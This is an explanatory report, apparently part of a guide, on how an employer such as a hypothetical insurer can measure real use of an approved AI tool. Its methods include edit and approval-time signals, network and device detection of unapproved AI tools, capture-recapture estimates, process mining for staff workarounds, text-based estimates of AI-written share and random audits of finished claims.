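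A deployer that wants to compare retention between teams should therefore settle its definitions before looking at the results. The insurer would need to decide whether correcting a customer's address counts as an edit, and whether to compare the draft with the first version filed or the version on file a month later. It should also compare similar claims, because a team that handles disputed fires will rewrite more than one that handles cracked windscreens.

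### What an edited draft means

Edit distance measures how much someone changed a draft, usually by counting the words or characters they added, removed or replaced. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a simple version from a scribe pilot at the University of California, Davis:

- **Share changed** = word edits ÷ words in the final note

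The median was 9%, and physicians left 15% of notes completely unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 2% of words changed to 69%. Because of a technical problem, the vendor could supply the figure for only 960 of 7,545 notes, so even a measure this basic may be missing for most of a deployer's records.

Physicians in the pilot also checked 356 drafts for mistakes and judged that 5.3% contained one that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. The researchers did not match these ratings to the editing figures, so they can't say whether the unedited notes were the accurate ones.

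Edit distance gives every word the same weight. Suppose the insurer's tool drafts a 200-word letter saying that a policy does not cover a leak. A handler checks the policy and deletes "not", which reverses the decision but changes only about 0.5% of the text. A colleague dislikes the tool's tone and rewrites 40% of another letter without checking the decision. Judged by edit distance, the second letter would look much more thoroughly reviewed.

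People edit drafts for many reasons besides error. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians corrected mistakes and restored missing details, but also rewrote text to fit their specialty's conventions and meet billing and legal requirements. Some used only the sections they considered reliable. A high edit rate might therefore reflect a bad tool, a conscientious user or a field with strict documentation requirements. At Davis, the median share changed was 34% in ear, nose and throat notes and 8% in family practice notes, although the ear, nose and throat figure comes from only 21 notes.

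The measured share also depends on whether the denominator is the length of the draft or of the final note. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, an Australian study, the median draft was 168 words, and doctors typically added about 50 words and deleted none. A note with those figures would keep the whole draft, but the draft would make up only 77% of the final 218 words. One dashboard could correctly show full retention while another showed that the doctor wrote nearly a quarter of the note.

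Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the proportions of unedited and heavily edited notes over time, as a sign of whether physicians are staying vigilant. That is a better use of the measure than judging single notes. If the share of drafts the insurer's handlers left untouched rose from 15% to 60%, either the drafts had improved or the handlers had stopped checking them. The insurer would then know to review some claims to find out which.

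### Fast approval and slow approval

Approval time looks like a more direct test of whether anyone read the draft. The Australian study's estimates imply a reading speed of about 240 words a minute, so a 300-word assessment would take about 75 seconds to read. A handler who approves one five seconds after opening it almost certainly hasn't read it all in that time. They may have read it earlier in a preview, or checked only the payment figure because the rest was standard wording, but hundreds of five-second approvals would be hard to explain that way.

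A long approval time is much weaker evidence, because the handler might have read every line or left the draft open while doing something else. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly elapsed time can mislead. Among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (code changes proposed for a project) from AI agents, the median time from request to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Someone looking only at that increase might wrongly conclude that reviewers had become more careful.

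Other evidence suggests the opposite. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers left about 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their later reviews than in their first ones. Yu and colleagues think the requests probably waited longer in a queue and got less attention once someone reached them. The agents' code may also have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers did not measure its quality directly, though the same projects did not become more lenient towards human-written code over the period.

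Comments are another, imperfect clue to how closely people review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its engineers to double their output. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half. A reviewer can read good code carefully and approve it without comment. The fall in written comments is more worrying than the number of silent approvals because it reflects a change in reviewers' behavior.

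Staff may type less without paying less attention. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that emergency clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in each AI-assisted note. But in a comparison of the same clinicians' notes with and without AI, active editing time was about the same. Someone who looked only at a keystroke log would have inferred a large drop in effort that the editing times didn't show.

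Hutchison and colleagues inserted deliberately wrong suggestions into the students' work to test whether approval time predicted how many of them students would accept. Students who spent longer looking at suggestions accepted somewhat fewer of the wrong ones, but the correlation was weak (−0.26, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one). How often students pressed tab to accept a suggestion and left it unchanged was a much stronger predictor (0.73). Part of that correlation is automatic, since a student who accepts nearly everything will accept the wrong suggestions too.

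If the insurer knew from a separate check that 5% of drafts contained a serious mistake, and mistakes occurred independently, the chance of 100 drafts containing none would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A handler who accepted 100 in a row without changing anything would almost certainly have let at least one serious mistake through. The insurer could infer this without timing anyone, but only if the drafts for that handler's claims were as error-prone as the average.

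Recording what people consult may reveal more than recording how long they take. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers of AI-drafted briefs could look up the source of a figure. In all 20 reviews where they looked up a line exposing a wrong figure, they corrected it. All 16 wrong figures that got through were in reviews where they had not looked at such a line. When the instructions put the drafts' error rate at 3% instead of the true 30%, reviewers looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. When the instructions gave the true rate, they looked something up in every review. The experiment was small and doesn't show how often office staff would check a source.

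The insurer could apply the idea by having its tool link each statement in a draft to the policy clause or photograph it's based on, and log whether the handler opens the link. A missing click wouldn't prove that a handler had skipped the check, since they might have had the policy open in another window.

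## How can a deployer detect other AI tools in use?

Even a log that followed every claim from arrival to result would cover only the approved tool. If a handler settles a claim without opening that tool, the insurer's claims system will show that the claim was settled, but not whether the handler used another AI tool. The insurer can ask staff, with the usual problems of surveys. Otherwise it has to look for traces of other tools on its network and computers and in its administrative records.

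### Network traffic

Many employers send web traffic through a proxy, a server between staff computers and the internet that can log each connection. A *cloud access security broker* can compare these logs with a catalogue of online services and report which ones staff use. Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores* describes a catalogue of over 31,000 apps, and Microsoft has counted more than 1,000 generative AI apps in it. By default, the software can't detect an app missing from the catalogue, so a new AI service may go unnoticed until someone adds it.

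Microsoft sells a network tool that lists who used each AI service, how often, and how much data they sent and received. An employee who sends several megabytes to a chatbot is more likely to have attached a document than typed a question.

A deployer's logs determine whether it can connect any of this to a person. According to Microsoft, the standard log from one type of Cisco firewall omits usernames, full web addresses and the amount of data uploaded. With that log, the insurer might learn that someone in the building had used a chatbot, but not who. If a log does include usernames, Microsoft can match them to staff accounts and break down the results by department.

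A handler who uses a chatbot on a personal phone with a mobile connection leaves nothing in these logs. A company laptop used at home may also leave nothing, unless it runs software that reports its traffic. A *local model*, which runs entirely on the user's computer, sends nothing to an outside service. When a vendor adds AI features to software the insurer has already approved, the traffic may go to the same vendor as before and look no different. Canale and Soulis add that network logs show a connection to an AI company but not which program made it. So an approved application and an unapproved script look the same if they use the same company's models.

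Encryption doesn't completely hide what people send. Canale and Soulis cite a study that inferred the topic of 53% of an AI assistant's encrypted responses from patterns in the traffic. Such methods need specially trained models and don't show which program or person was responsible for the traffic. They would also reveal more about people's conversations than a deployer needs to count the AI tools in use.

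### Installed and running software

A software inventory lists the programs installed on each company computer. It can find desktop AI apps, including some that run local models, and the deployer can usually tell whose computer they are on. But it doesn't show whether anyone has opened a program, and it misses AI websites and home-made scripts because neither needs installing.

Monitoring software on the computer can also detect which AI tools are running. Microsoft has a preview feature that looks for a fixed list of AI agents on Windows computers enrolled in its security service. It counts each combination of user, device and type of agent once. Someone who runs the coding agent Claude Code in 15 project folders on one computer appears once. Running two agents on each of two computers would make the same person appear four times. A deployer would need to group these entries by person to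 count users.

A deployer can detect little of what staff do on personal devices. According to *Shadow IT* (2023), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, device-management software should identify any device on the company network that the company doesn't own. The insurer could then see that a handler had connected a private laptop, but not what the handler did with it.

### Administrative traces

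Some AI tools leave traces in records that the employer keeps for other reasons. With *single sign-on*, staff use their company account to log in to other services. Cloudflare's *Review out-of-band AI use* recommends checking the login records for AI tools, which requires no extra software on anyone's computer. However, CloudEagle, a software vendor, points out that these records don't show AI tools that staff open with a personal login.

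Account permissions are another clue. When someone connects an AI note-taking app to their work calendar, the company's account system records that the app has access. Astra Bastion, which sells detection software, searches for these permissions. The permissions identify the account and the data the app can reach, but a person may have granted access a year ago and never used the app again.

Expense claims show who bought an AI tool and which one, but only if that person asked to be reimbursed. In the Melbourne study, far more people used free public tools than paid for one themselves, so expense claims would miss most outside use.

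| Where the deployer looks | What it can find | Whom it can identify | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy or cloud access broker | Connections to listed AI services | The account holder, if logs include usernames | Personal devices on other networks, local models, many AI features in approved software |
| Software inventory | Installed AI programs | The computer's usual user | Personal devices, AI websites, home-made scripts, AI features in approved software |
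| Device monitoring | Running AI programs, including some local models | The user who is logged in | Personal devices, unlisted tools, some brief use, many AI features in approved software |
| Sign-on records and permissions | AI services linked to a company account | The account holder | Personal logins, local models, features that need no new permission |
| Expense claims | Paid subscriptions | The person claiming | Free tools, privately paid subscriptions, features included in approved software |

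Akto's *Shadow AI Detection for Enterprise AI Security* recommends combining network, identity and device data because each leaves gaps. Akto sells security products, but the table supports its advice. Even the combined data would miss a handler who uses a private account on a personal phone. It could also miss an AI feature that a vendor switches on inside approved software, so the insurer would have to check that software's own settings and logs. In September 2026, the NCSC told security teams not to assume they were seeing everything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

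### Why behaviour doesn't identify an AI agent

Lists of known products miss home-made scripts, so a deployer might try to recognise AI agents by what they do. Canale and Soulis argue that this isn't enough, because plenty of ordinary software behaves similarly. A typical agent exchanges messages with an AI service and runs commands on the computer in between. An installer for a package of code may also download files from the internet and run commands to set them up.

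They describe two programs as *behavioural twins* if they behave identically but connect to different services. One of their test agents was a short script that kept a connection open to Anthropic's AI service while running commands. Its twin was the same script connected to a public index of Python software. The argument divides what a detector can observe into two parts:

- **Observable traces** = (behaviour, identity)

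Behaviour includes which programs start which others and how often they connect to the internet. Identity covers the names of the software and of the service it connects to. Twins are an AI agent and an ordinary script that behave the same way. However much behavioural data it has, a detector that uses only behaviour must either miss the agent or flag the script as well, which is a false alarm.

The argument applies only to programs whose measured behaviour is the same. AI services often send their answers a few words at a time, so a detector that measured this timing might distinguish an agent from other software. Canale and Soulis accept this possibility but didn't test it.

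### Agent Detector and its test

Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows, recognises AI tools by both their behaviour and their identifying details. It scans a computer every hour without reading prompts or files. Its catalogue contains identifying details for 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services, including companies that resell access to other companies' models. The program checks whether running software is connected to one of these services and whether it also runs commands. It also uses evidence from settings, installed programs and records of recent use.

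Agent Detector deliberately ignores web browsers because Canale and Soulis think a proxy is the natural place to monitor them. So it would miss a claims handler who pastes a claim file into a chatbot's website, which is probably a more common form of shadow AI in an insurance office than a home-made agent.

The researchers tested Agent Detector on 12 synthetic agents, which imitated the connections and commands of real ones without doing any work. They also included three AI components, such as a program that contacts a model but can't act on its answers, and nine benign workloads. Three of the workloads were behavioural twins, and most of the others were ordinary programming tasks. The researchers ran everything five times with ordinary user rights and compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. The table counts a program as flagged if a method flagged it in most runs.

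| Method | Agents found (of 12) | AI components found (of 3) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of script-running programs | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural methods flagged all three twins and a routine package installation. On the researchers' workstation, the broader method also flagged a code editor and Windows' file manager. The name-based method found none of the synthetic agents because none was a known product, but it found real AI tools on the same machine.

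Agent Detector's perfect score has several caveats. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. When the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12. They had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases, so its results on those cases don't measure how well it would handle new ones. They ran each scan within about half a minute of the agent starting, when its traces were easiest to find.

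Canale and Soulis say a test on one workstation can't rank the detectors. With so few cases, the confidence intervals overlap, and the false alarm rate depends on how many twins the researchers chose to include. The test is more useful for showing which kinds of evidence each method lacks. Nobody has yet measured how many agents Agent Detector would find in a real workforce, or how many people it would wrongly flag.

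### Intermittent use

Real agents often connect for a few seconds, stop and connect again. To imitate this, the researchers ran an agent that contacted an AI service every ten seconds and closed each connection after five seconds. They scanned for it with Agent Detector at 40 random moments and found it in 15 scans, or 37.5% (95% interval 23% to 54%).

Even if each scan has a low chance of finding an agent, repeated scans are likely to detect people who use one often. If each hourly scan has an independent 37.5% chance of finding an agent while it is working, an employee who runs it for one hour on each of 20 working days has an over 99.9% chance of appearing at least once that month (1 − 0.625^20). An employee who runs it for only one hour all month has a 37.5% chance, so the month's list would miss most of these occasional users.

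The chance of detecting an agent also depends on the AI company. Anthropic publishes internet addresses that only its AI service uses, so Agent Detector can recognise them at any time. Other companies share addresses with unrelated websites, so the program identifies their services from the computer's temporary record of recently looked-up domain names. In the tests, this record lasted between one and five minutes. An hourly scan will usually miss an agent that has kept the same connection open for longer than that. A deployer that used these scans to compare AI companies could wrongly conclude that the services that are easier to detect are more popular.

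Well-known commercial tools are easier to find than home-made scripts because they leave folders and usage records behind.

### Telling the user

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window but doesn't block the agent. The window lists the AI tools on the computer, marks each one as approved or not, and links to the employer's AI policy. It has no close button, and its only button doesn't work until the user ticks a box to say they have read the policy. The window comes back after every scan as long as the program still detects the agent. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that users may tire of it.

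The program records which version of the message each user accepted. This record is useful evidence that the employer informed its staff, but it doesn't prove that anyone read the message. The researchers note that any software running under the user's account could create the same record.

Other discovery tools usually work silently. Microsoft tells administrators that staff won't notice its network discovery unless the company blocks an app. Silent monitoring makes changes in detections easier to interpret. Once the insurer's staff start seeing the notice, a fall in detections could mean that they have stopped using outside tools or that they have moved to their phones. Canale and Soulis recommend a silent trial first, mainly to find false alarms before the notice interrupts anyone. They also say that employers must tell staff about the monitoring, since hourly findings about a named person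 add up to a timeline of when that person works with AI.

### Estimating what two detectors both miss

A deployer can use two incomplete lists of users to estimate how many users are missing from both. The method, *capture-recapture*, is best known from wildlife studies, though *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* dates the underlying calculation to at least 1787. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and let them go. The share of marked animals in a later catch suggests what share of the population they caught the first time.

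Suppose the insurer checks its entire workforce for a month. Its proxy logs identify 120 people who used outside AI tools, its device monitoring identifies 90, and 36 people are on both lists. The proxy therefore found 36 of the 90 people on the other list, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all users, then 120 people are 40% of the total:

- **Estimated users** = 120 × 90 ÷ 36 = 300

The two lists name 174 different people (120 + 90 − 36), so the estimate implies that both detectors missed another 126. It is uncertain even if the method's assumptions hold. With 84 people only on the proxy's list and 54 only on the other:

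- **Standard error** = √(120 × 90 × 84 × 54 ÷ 36³) ≈ 32
- **95% interval** = 300 ± 1.96 × 32, or roughly 240 to 360

### Why heavy users make the estimate too low

The calculation assumes that the lists are *independent*, meaning that being on one doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains that the estimate will be too low if people on one list are more likely to be on the other, and too high if they are less likely.

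Heavy users cause the first problem because both detectors have more chances to find them. Suppose the insurer really has 500 users of outside tools, 100 of them heavy.

| Group | Actual users | Proxy finds | Device monitoring finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Light users | 400 | 60 | 40 | 6 |
| All users | 500 | 120 | 90 | 36 |

The totals are the same as before, so the insurer would again estimate 300 users and miss the other 200. Heavy users are a fifth of all users but account for 30 of the 36 people on both lists. The proxy finds 40% of the people that device monitoring finds, but only 24% of all users.

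Disease researchers have the same difficulty. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe cases, which can make the estimated number of cases too low and the reporting system look more complete than it is. The insurer would believe that its two detectors had found 58% of users (174 of 300) when they had found only 35% (174 of 500).

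Within each group in the table, the detectors are independent. If the insurer could separate heavy users from light ones, it could calculate 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100 and 60 × 40 ÷ 6 = 400, which add up to the right total. But it would need to measure use in the same way on both lists, and an estimate based on six matches is very imprecise.

### Other errors in the estimate

The estimate can be too high if the two lists catch different kinds of people, which may happen when the device monitoring ignores browsers, as Agent Detector does. For example, programmers might use agents while claims handlers use chatbot websites. Few people would then be on both lists, even if the detectors found nearly everyone.

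Failed matches have a similar effect, as *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities* warns. If one of the insurer's lists names accounts and the other names laptops, the insurer might miss 6 of the 36 matches, and the estimate would rise to 120 × 90 ÷ 30 = 360. False alarms can also inflate the estimate. If 20 people who were only on the proxy's list hadn't used an AI tool, the corrected estimate would be 100 × 90 ÷ 36 = 250.

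With only two lists, the insurer can't test whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources for this reason. Sign-on and permission records could provide the third. The method requires matching individual people across lists, so an anonymous survey couldn't be one of the sources, but it could provide a rough check on the total.

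The method can account for people whom the detectors happened to miss, but even a third list wouldn't help it count people whom none of the detectors could find, such as handlers who use AI only on their own phones. If the insurer had removed false alarms and matched its lists carefully, it could treat the 174 named people as a minimum. The estimate of 300 would probably be too low if both detectors covered the same kinds of tools.

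### Did the other tool replace the approved one?

Finding an AI tool doesn't prove that anyone used it for work. On Canale and Soulis's workstation, Agent Detector reported two background services belonging to AI apps as active. Both ran whether or not anyone was using the apps, so the researchers recommend counting such services separately.

Someone who uses an outside tool may not be replacing the approved one. A handler might ask a chatbot for a recipe, or use it for a task that the claims tool can't do. Some handlers use both tools on the same claim, as they did on at least 500 of the insurer's 10,000 claims. A count of 300 users, like the count from a survey, doesn't show how much work went through outside tools.

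Timing can provide better evidence. If a handler opened a claim, sent a large file to a chatbot a few minutes later and never started a session in the approved tool, the handler probably used the chatbot instead for that claim. To find such cases, the insurer would have to combine three sets of records about a named employee, which is far more intrusive than counting tools.

A deployer could compare teams. If traffic to chatbots rose in one team while its use of the approved tool fell, and neither changed elsewhere, a plausible explanation would be that the team had replaced the tool with chatbots. But the team might also have started handling a type of claim that the tool doesn't cover, and be using chatbots for that work.

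## How can the log be checked against the work itself?

The insurer can test its AI log by comparing it with the finished work. Its claims system holds a decision for each of the month's 10,000 claims, even if the handler used a chatbot without the insurer noticing.

### Matching sessions to claims

*Reconciliation* means comparing two records of the same events and explaining the differences, as accountants do with a ledger and a bank statement. If every AI session has a claim number, the insurer can use it to match the AI log to the claims system.

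Some finished claims will have no matching session, as is the case for 2,000 of the insurer's claims. There may also be sessions with no matching claim, which the handler may have opened to raise the count, used for something else or logged without the claim number.

The join can also show that a draft came after the decision it was meant to support. If a handler filed a decision at 10:30 and the tool produced its draft at 16:55, the draft can't have contributed to that decision.

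All 2,000 of the insurer's empty sessions belong to real claims, so none would appear as a session without a claim. If handlers opened 600 of them after filing the decision, reconciliation would detect those and cut apparent use from 80% to 74%, still far above the true 50%. It would miss the other 1,400 empty sessions and the 1,000 drafts that handlers discarded.

Late data entry can hide even an impossible sequence. If a handler decides a claim at ten, opens an empty session at noon and records the decision at four, the combined records from the two systems look normal.

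### Process mining

*Process mining* uses the times at which computer systems recorded each step of a piece of work to reconstruct how people did it. The sequence of steps for one case is called a *trace*. *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations* (Grohs, Cordes and Rehse, 2025) defines *conformance checking* as comparing traces with a model of how the process should run and flagging any differences, such as skipped steps.

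Suppose that in the insurer's model, a handler receives a claim, opens the draft and then files a decision. Three invented traces show what the check can find.

| Claim | Recorded trace | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| A | Received 09:00, draft opened 09:20, decision filed 09:45 | Fits the model |
| B | Received 09:05, decision filed 10:10 | Nobody opened a draft |
| C | Received 09:10, decision filed 10:30, draft opened 16:55 | The draft came too late |

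Claim A fits the model, but its handler could have ignored the draft and pasted the file into ChatGPT at 09:25.

In *A process mining-based analysis of business process work-arounds*, Outmazgin and Soffer (2014) began with 25 interviews at five organisations, in which staff described six types of deliberate workaround. They then searched for these in two years of logs from five purchasing processes and found that four of the six types left a recognisable pattern.

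One pattern for skipped steps flags a step if none of the steps that should come directly before it appear earlier in the trace, so it would flag claims B and C. In three organisations with much the same process for approving purchase requests, this pattern appeared in 5%, 53% and 75% of cases. Across 20 steps, staff tended to skip the slower ones more often (correlation 0.61).

A long wait followed by very quick steps also suggests that staff did the work outside the system and recorded it later. In one example, a purchase request waited 15 days for a director's approval, and then the last two steps each took less than a minute. Outmazgin and Soffer infer that staff had gone ahead with the purchase without waiting. If one of the insurer's claims sat untouched for four days, and its handler then opened the draft, filed the decision and sent the letter within a minute, the handler had probably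 decided the claim outside the system.

The other two types left no general pattern. In one, staff split a large purchase into several small ones to avoid extra approvals, and each small purchase looked normal by itself. An empty session also looks normal by itself if a handler opens it at the right moment on a real claim.

### SWORD and its false alarms

These patterns require someone to specify in advance how the process should run. A framework called SWORD, short for Semi-automated WORkaround Detection, relies less on such knowledge because many of its checks look for cases that differ from the average. It has 22 patterns, which concern the order of steps, the data entered, who did the work and how long it took. Many of them give each case a score:

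- **Deviation score** = (value for this case − average for all cases) ÷ standard deviation

If claims take three days on average with a standard deviation of one day, a claim that takes eight days scores 5 because it is five standard deviations above the average. An analyst then shows the highest-scoring cases to someone who knows the work and asks what happened.

SWORD's developers tested it on a week of records from a Dutch university hospital, covering 341 emergency visits and 31 stays on a nursing ward. They could use nine of the patterns with this data. They interviewed one doctor from each department for an hour and a half and identified 11 types of workaround, seven in the emergency department and four on the ward.

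One pattern matched emergency visits that seemed to last more than three days, although patients always leave within 24 hours. Staff couldn't discharge a patient in the software until a nurse had recorded certain checks, some irrelevant to the patient's illness. When the department was busy, staff sent patients home anyway and listed them as elsewhere in the hospital until someone had time to complete the record.

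The test shows that SWORD can find workarounds quickly, but it doesn't show what share of them SWORD finds or how many of its alarms are false. SWORD also can't find workarounds that leave no record in the hospital's systems, such as a nurse phoning the pharmacy to check on a prescription.

Löhr, Bartelheimer and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the LongSWORD*, counted false alarms when they applied an extended set of 24 patterns for detecting workarounds at two German companies. At a manufacturer of safety equipment, seven patterns found workarounds that the company's experts confirmed, and eight produced only false alarms. At a fuel company, one pattern found confirmed workarounds and five gave false alarms. These figures count patterns rather than cases, so they don't show what share of flagged cases were false alarms. Some of the false alarms came from rare cases that staff had handled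 as intended.

The work also took more effort than the researchers had expected. They had to clean the data, learn how each company's systems worked and find experts who were willing to discuss workarounds. They say finding the workarounds alone wouldn't have justified the effort, though both companies came to understand their processes better.

Combining the patterns may reduce the experts' workload. *Whetting the SWORD* (2024) describes a hospital study in which a statistical model learned from an expert's judgements of only 10 to 15 cases. The model reached an F1 score of about 0.75, which combines the share of flagged cases that are workarounds with the share of workarounds it flags. If both were 75%, a quarter of the flagged cases would be false alarms and the model would miss a quarter of the workarounds.

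Searching for unusual cases works poorly when workarounds are common. Böhmer and Rinderle-Ma (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Business Process Runtime Behavior*, note that methods without labelled examples usually rely on normal behaviour being much more frequent than abnormal behaviour, and perform much worse when it isn't. On the Dutch wards described earlier, nearly two thirds of medication administrations involved a workaround. The approved tool contributed to only half of the insurer's claims, so a claim that bypassed it wouldn't stand out.

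Löhr and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the whole process instead, such as a shift in average completion time. Such a shift could reveal when a workaround became normal, but only if the insurer had records from before the change.

### Training a neural network to find workarounds

A neural network can learn more complicated patterns than an analyst could write down. In *Detecting Workarounds in Business Processes* (2020), Weinzierl, Wolf and colleagues tested a neural network method on three public logs of real processes. It worked best on standardised processes with little variation and many different activities.

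The same team published a later version in 2022. *Machine learning in business process management* (2024), a review, describes that version's two stages. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, removes noisy cases. A second network then sorts the remaining cases into types of workaround.

The second network needs labelled examples, and companies rarely have any, so the researchers added synthetic workarounds to real data. The network's ability to find these shows that it can learn the patterns the researchers chose, but gives little idea of how often it would miss a real workaround or raise a false alarm in an office. To train it on real examples, the insurer would first need handlers to identify the claims where they bypassed the tool, which would already give the insurer much of the information it wanted from the network.

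### Why a deviation needs an explanation

Even an accurate alarm means only that a case was different. Grohs and colleagues recommend ruling out an error in the log, an error in the model, and a justified exception before treating the difference as a true deviation.

Claim C has several possible explanations. The two systems' clocks might be out of sync. The insurer might have told handlers that simple windscreen claims don't need a draft, without updating the model. Or the tool might have been down that morning when a customer needed an emergency payment. If none of these applies, the handler may have opened the draft to raise the usage count or to check a decision already made, and the trace would look the same either way.

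More data can sometimes test an explanation. Outmazgin and Soffer found an employee who had approved purchases without authorisation. If the employee had been covering for absent colleagues, the approvals should have fallen into a few short periods, but they were scattered across the two years. This kind of check can rule out an explanation without showing the real reason.

The official process model can be a poor guide to how work is done. Both companies that Löhr and colleagues studied had only abstract models, and employees' established routines were a more accurate guide. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (2023), a study of a smaller company, likewise found that incomplete models made workarounds harder to detect and that people had to interpret the results.

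The claims system can mislead too, because staff also work around its forms. Zaheri and colleagues gave 15 people 675 records that didn't fit the forms they had to complete. They tried to resolve the problem in all but 22 of the records, typically by altering the data or using a field for something it wasn't meant for. Some entered only the first of three phone numbers. If the insurer required a draft for every claim over £1,000, a handler could avoid the tool by recording a claim as £999 and correcting the amount later. Reconciliation would classify that claim as one that never needed a session.

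### Estimating AI use from finished documents

Finished claim reports may contain evidence of AI use that neither system recorded. Style is an unreliable guide to whether AI helped write a particular report, but the insurer only needs to know what share of all its reports AI helped to write. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for estimating that share without classifying individual documents.

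The method treats a collection of documents as a mixture of human and AI-assisted writing. Suppose the word "notably" appears in 1% of sentences in reports that handlers wrote before they had AI, in 11% of sentences that AI writes and in 6% of sentences in this month's reports. An even mixture would produce that 6%:

- **AI share** = (6 − 1) ÷ (11 − 1) = 0.5, or 50%

One word would be a fragile guide, so the researchers used all the adjectives in a large set of peer reviews, the assessments that scientists write of each other's papers. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT and asked an AI model to write new ones from the same instructions. From these they estimated how likely each adjective was to appear in a human sentence and in an AI sentence. They then looked for the share, α, that best explained the newer reviews:

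- **Fit of α** = the sum, over all sentences, of log[(1 − α) × P + α × Q]

P is the probability of a sentence's adjectives in human writing, and Q is their probability in AI writing. The estimate is the α that gives the largest sum. To test the method, the researchers mixed human and AI text in known proportions and checked whether it recovered those proportions.

"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that AI had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. It found no significant sign of AI use in reviews for the Nature group of journals.

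A newer test shows that the method can mistake some ordinary human writing styles for AI. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applied a version of it to the summaries of scientific papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. With a single benchmark for all papers, the estimated AI share averaged 4.4% across groups defined by country and field. It was about 9% for the United States and 17% for economics and management.

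Wu and Yao then gave each group its own benchmark, built from papers by similar authors. This cut the standard deviation between groups from 5.2 to 1.6 percentage points, but the average false estimate stayed around 4% or 5%. Their 2021 test measures how much AI text the method finds where there is none, but not how much text from current models it would miss.

The insurer could build benchmarks from its own old reports, with a separate one for each type of claim. It would also need samples from the AI tools that handlers use now, and new samples whenever those tools changed, but it may not know which tools they are. Even a good estimate would cover only the writing, so it would miss a handler who used a chatbot to assess the damage and then wrote the report unaided. The estimate's most serious weakness is that it doesn't identify which tool was used.

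### How two errors can cancel

Suppose handlers used AI on 7,500 claims, and the insurer correctly estimates this number from its reports, but its log shows 8,000. The difference is 5% of all claims, about the size of the false estimates that Wu and Yao found in 2021 papers, so the insurer could reasonably conclude that two independent methods give consistent results and the log is sound.

The totals are close only because the log's 3,000 extra entries nearly offset the 2,500 claims that handlers did with outside tools. Real use of the approved tool counts toward both totals, so it cancels out when the insurer subtracts one from the other. The same two totals could come from a workforce that uses the approved tool much more or much less.

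| Approved tool contributed | Logged, but tool contributed nothing | Done with outside AI tools | Log total | Document total | Log coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 500 | 0 | 8,000 | 7,500 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 8,000 | 7,500 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 6,500 | 8,000 | 7,500 | 13% |

The two errors can cancel out because they have the same cause. A handler who dislikes the approved tool but has a usage target might open a session for the count and then do the claim in ChatGPT. This adds a log entry that shouldn't be there and an AI-assisted report that didn't come from the approved tool. The more often handlers do this, the larger both errors become, but the difference between the totals stays the same. Comparing totals can therefore miss bypass when there is also manufactured or partial use.

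The insurer can use the same data to estimate the AI share separately for claims with and without a session. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,500 outside-tool claims had no session and the other 1,000 had one.

- **Claims without a session** = 1,500 ÷ 2,000 = 75% AI-assisted
- **Claims with a session** = (5,000 + 1,000) ÷ 8,000 = 75% AI-assisted

If the approved tool were the only AI in use, the first figure should be close to zero. A figure of 75% is strong evidence of outside use, even if the method is wrong by several points. But this comparison can't detect the 1,000 claims on which handlers opened a session and then used another tool, so the insurer has to ask handlers about those.

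### A random audit of finished claims

In a random audit, the insurer picks finished claims by chance and asks the person who worked on each one to explain how they handled it. The insurer has to pick from all 10,000 claims, because picking only from logged sessions would leave out the 2,000 that never reached the tool. Handlers shouldn't know in advance which claims the insurer will pick.

With 200 claims, the insurer should expect about 100 in which the approved tool contributed, 50 that handlers did with an outside tool and 50 that they did by hand. The margin of error for the first group is:

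- **95% margin** = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 percentage points

The insurer would estimate the approved tool's real share at roughly 43% to 57%, and could reject the dashboard's figure of 80%. Halving the margin of error would require auditing 800 claims. The insurer can also use the same audit to estimate log validity and log coverage, each to within about 7 or 8 points, because the audit covers work done both inside and outside the approved tool.

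That margin is right only if each claim provides separate information. If the insurer picked two claims from each of its 100 handlers, and each handler worked the same way on every claim, the second claim would add nothing. The audit would be only as precise as one with 100 claims, with a margin of about 10 points.

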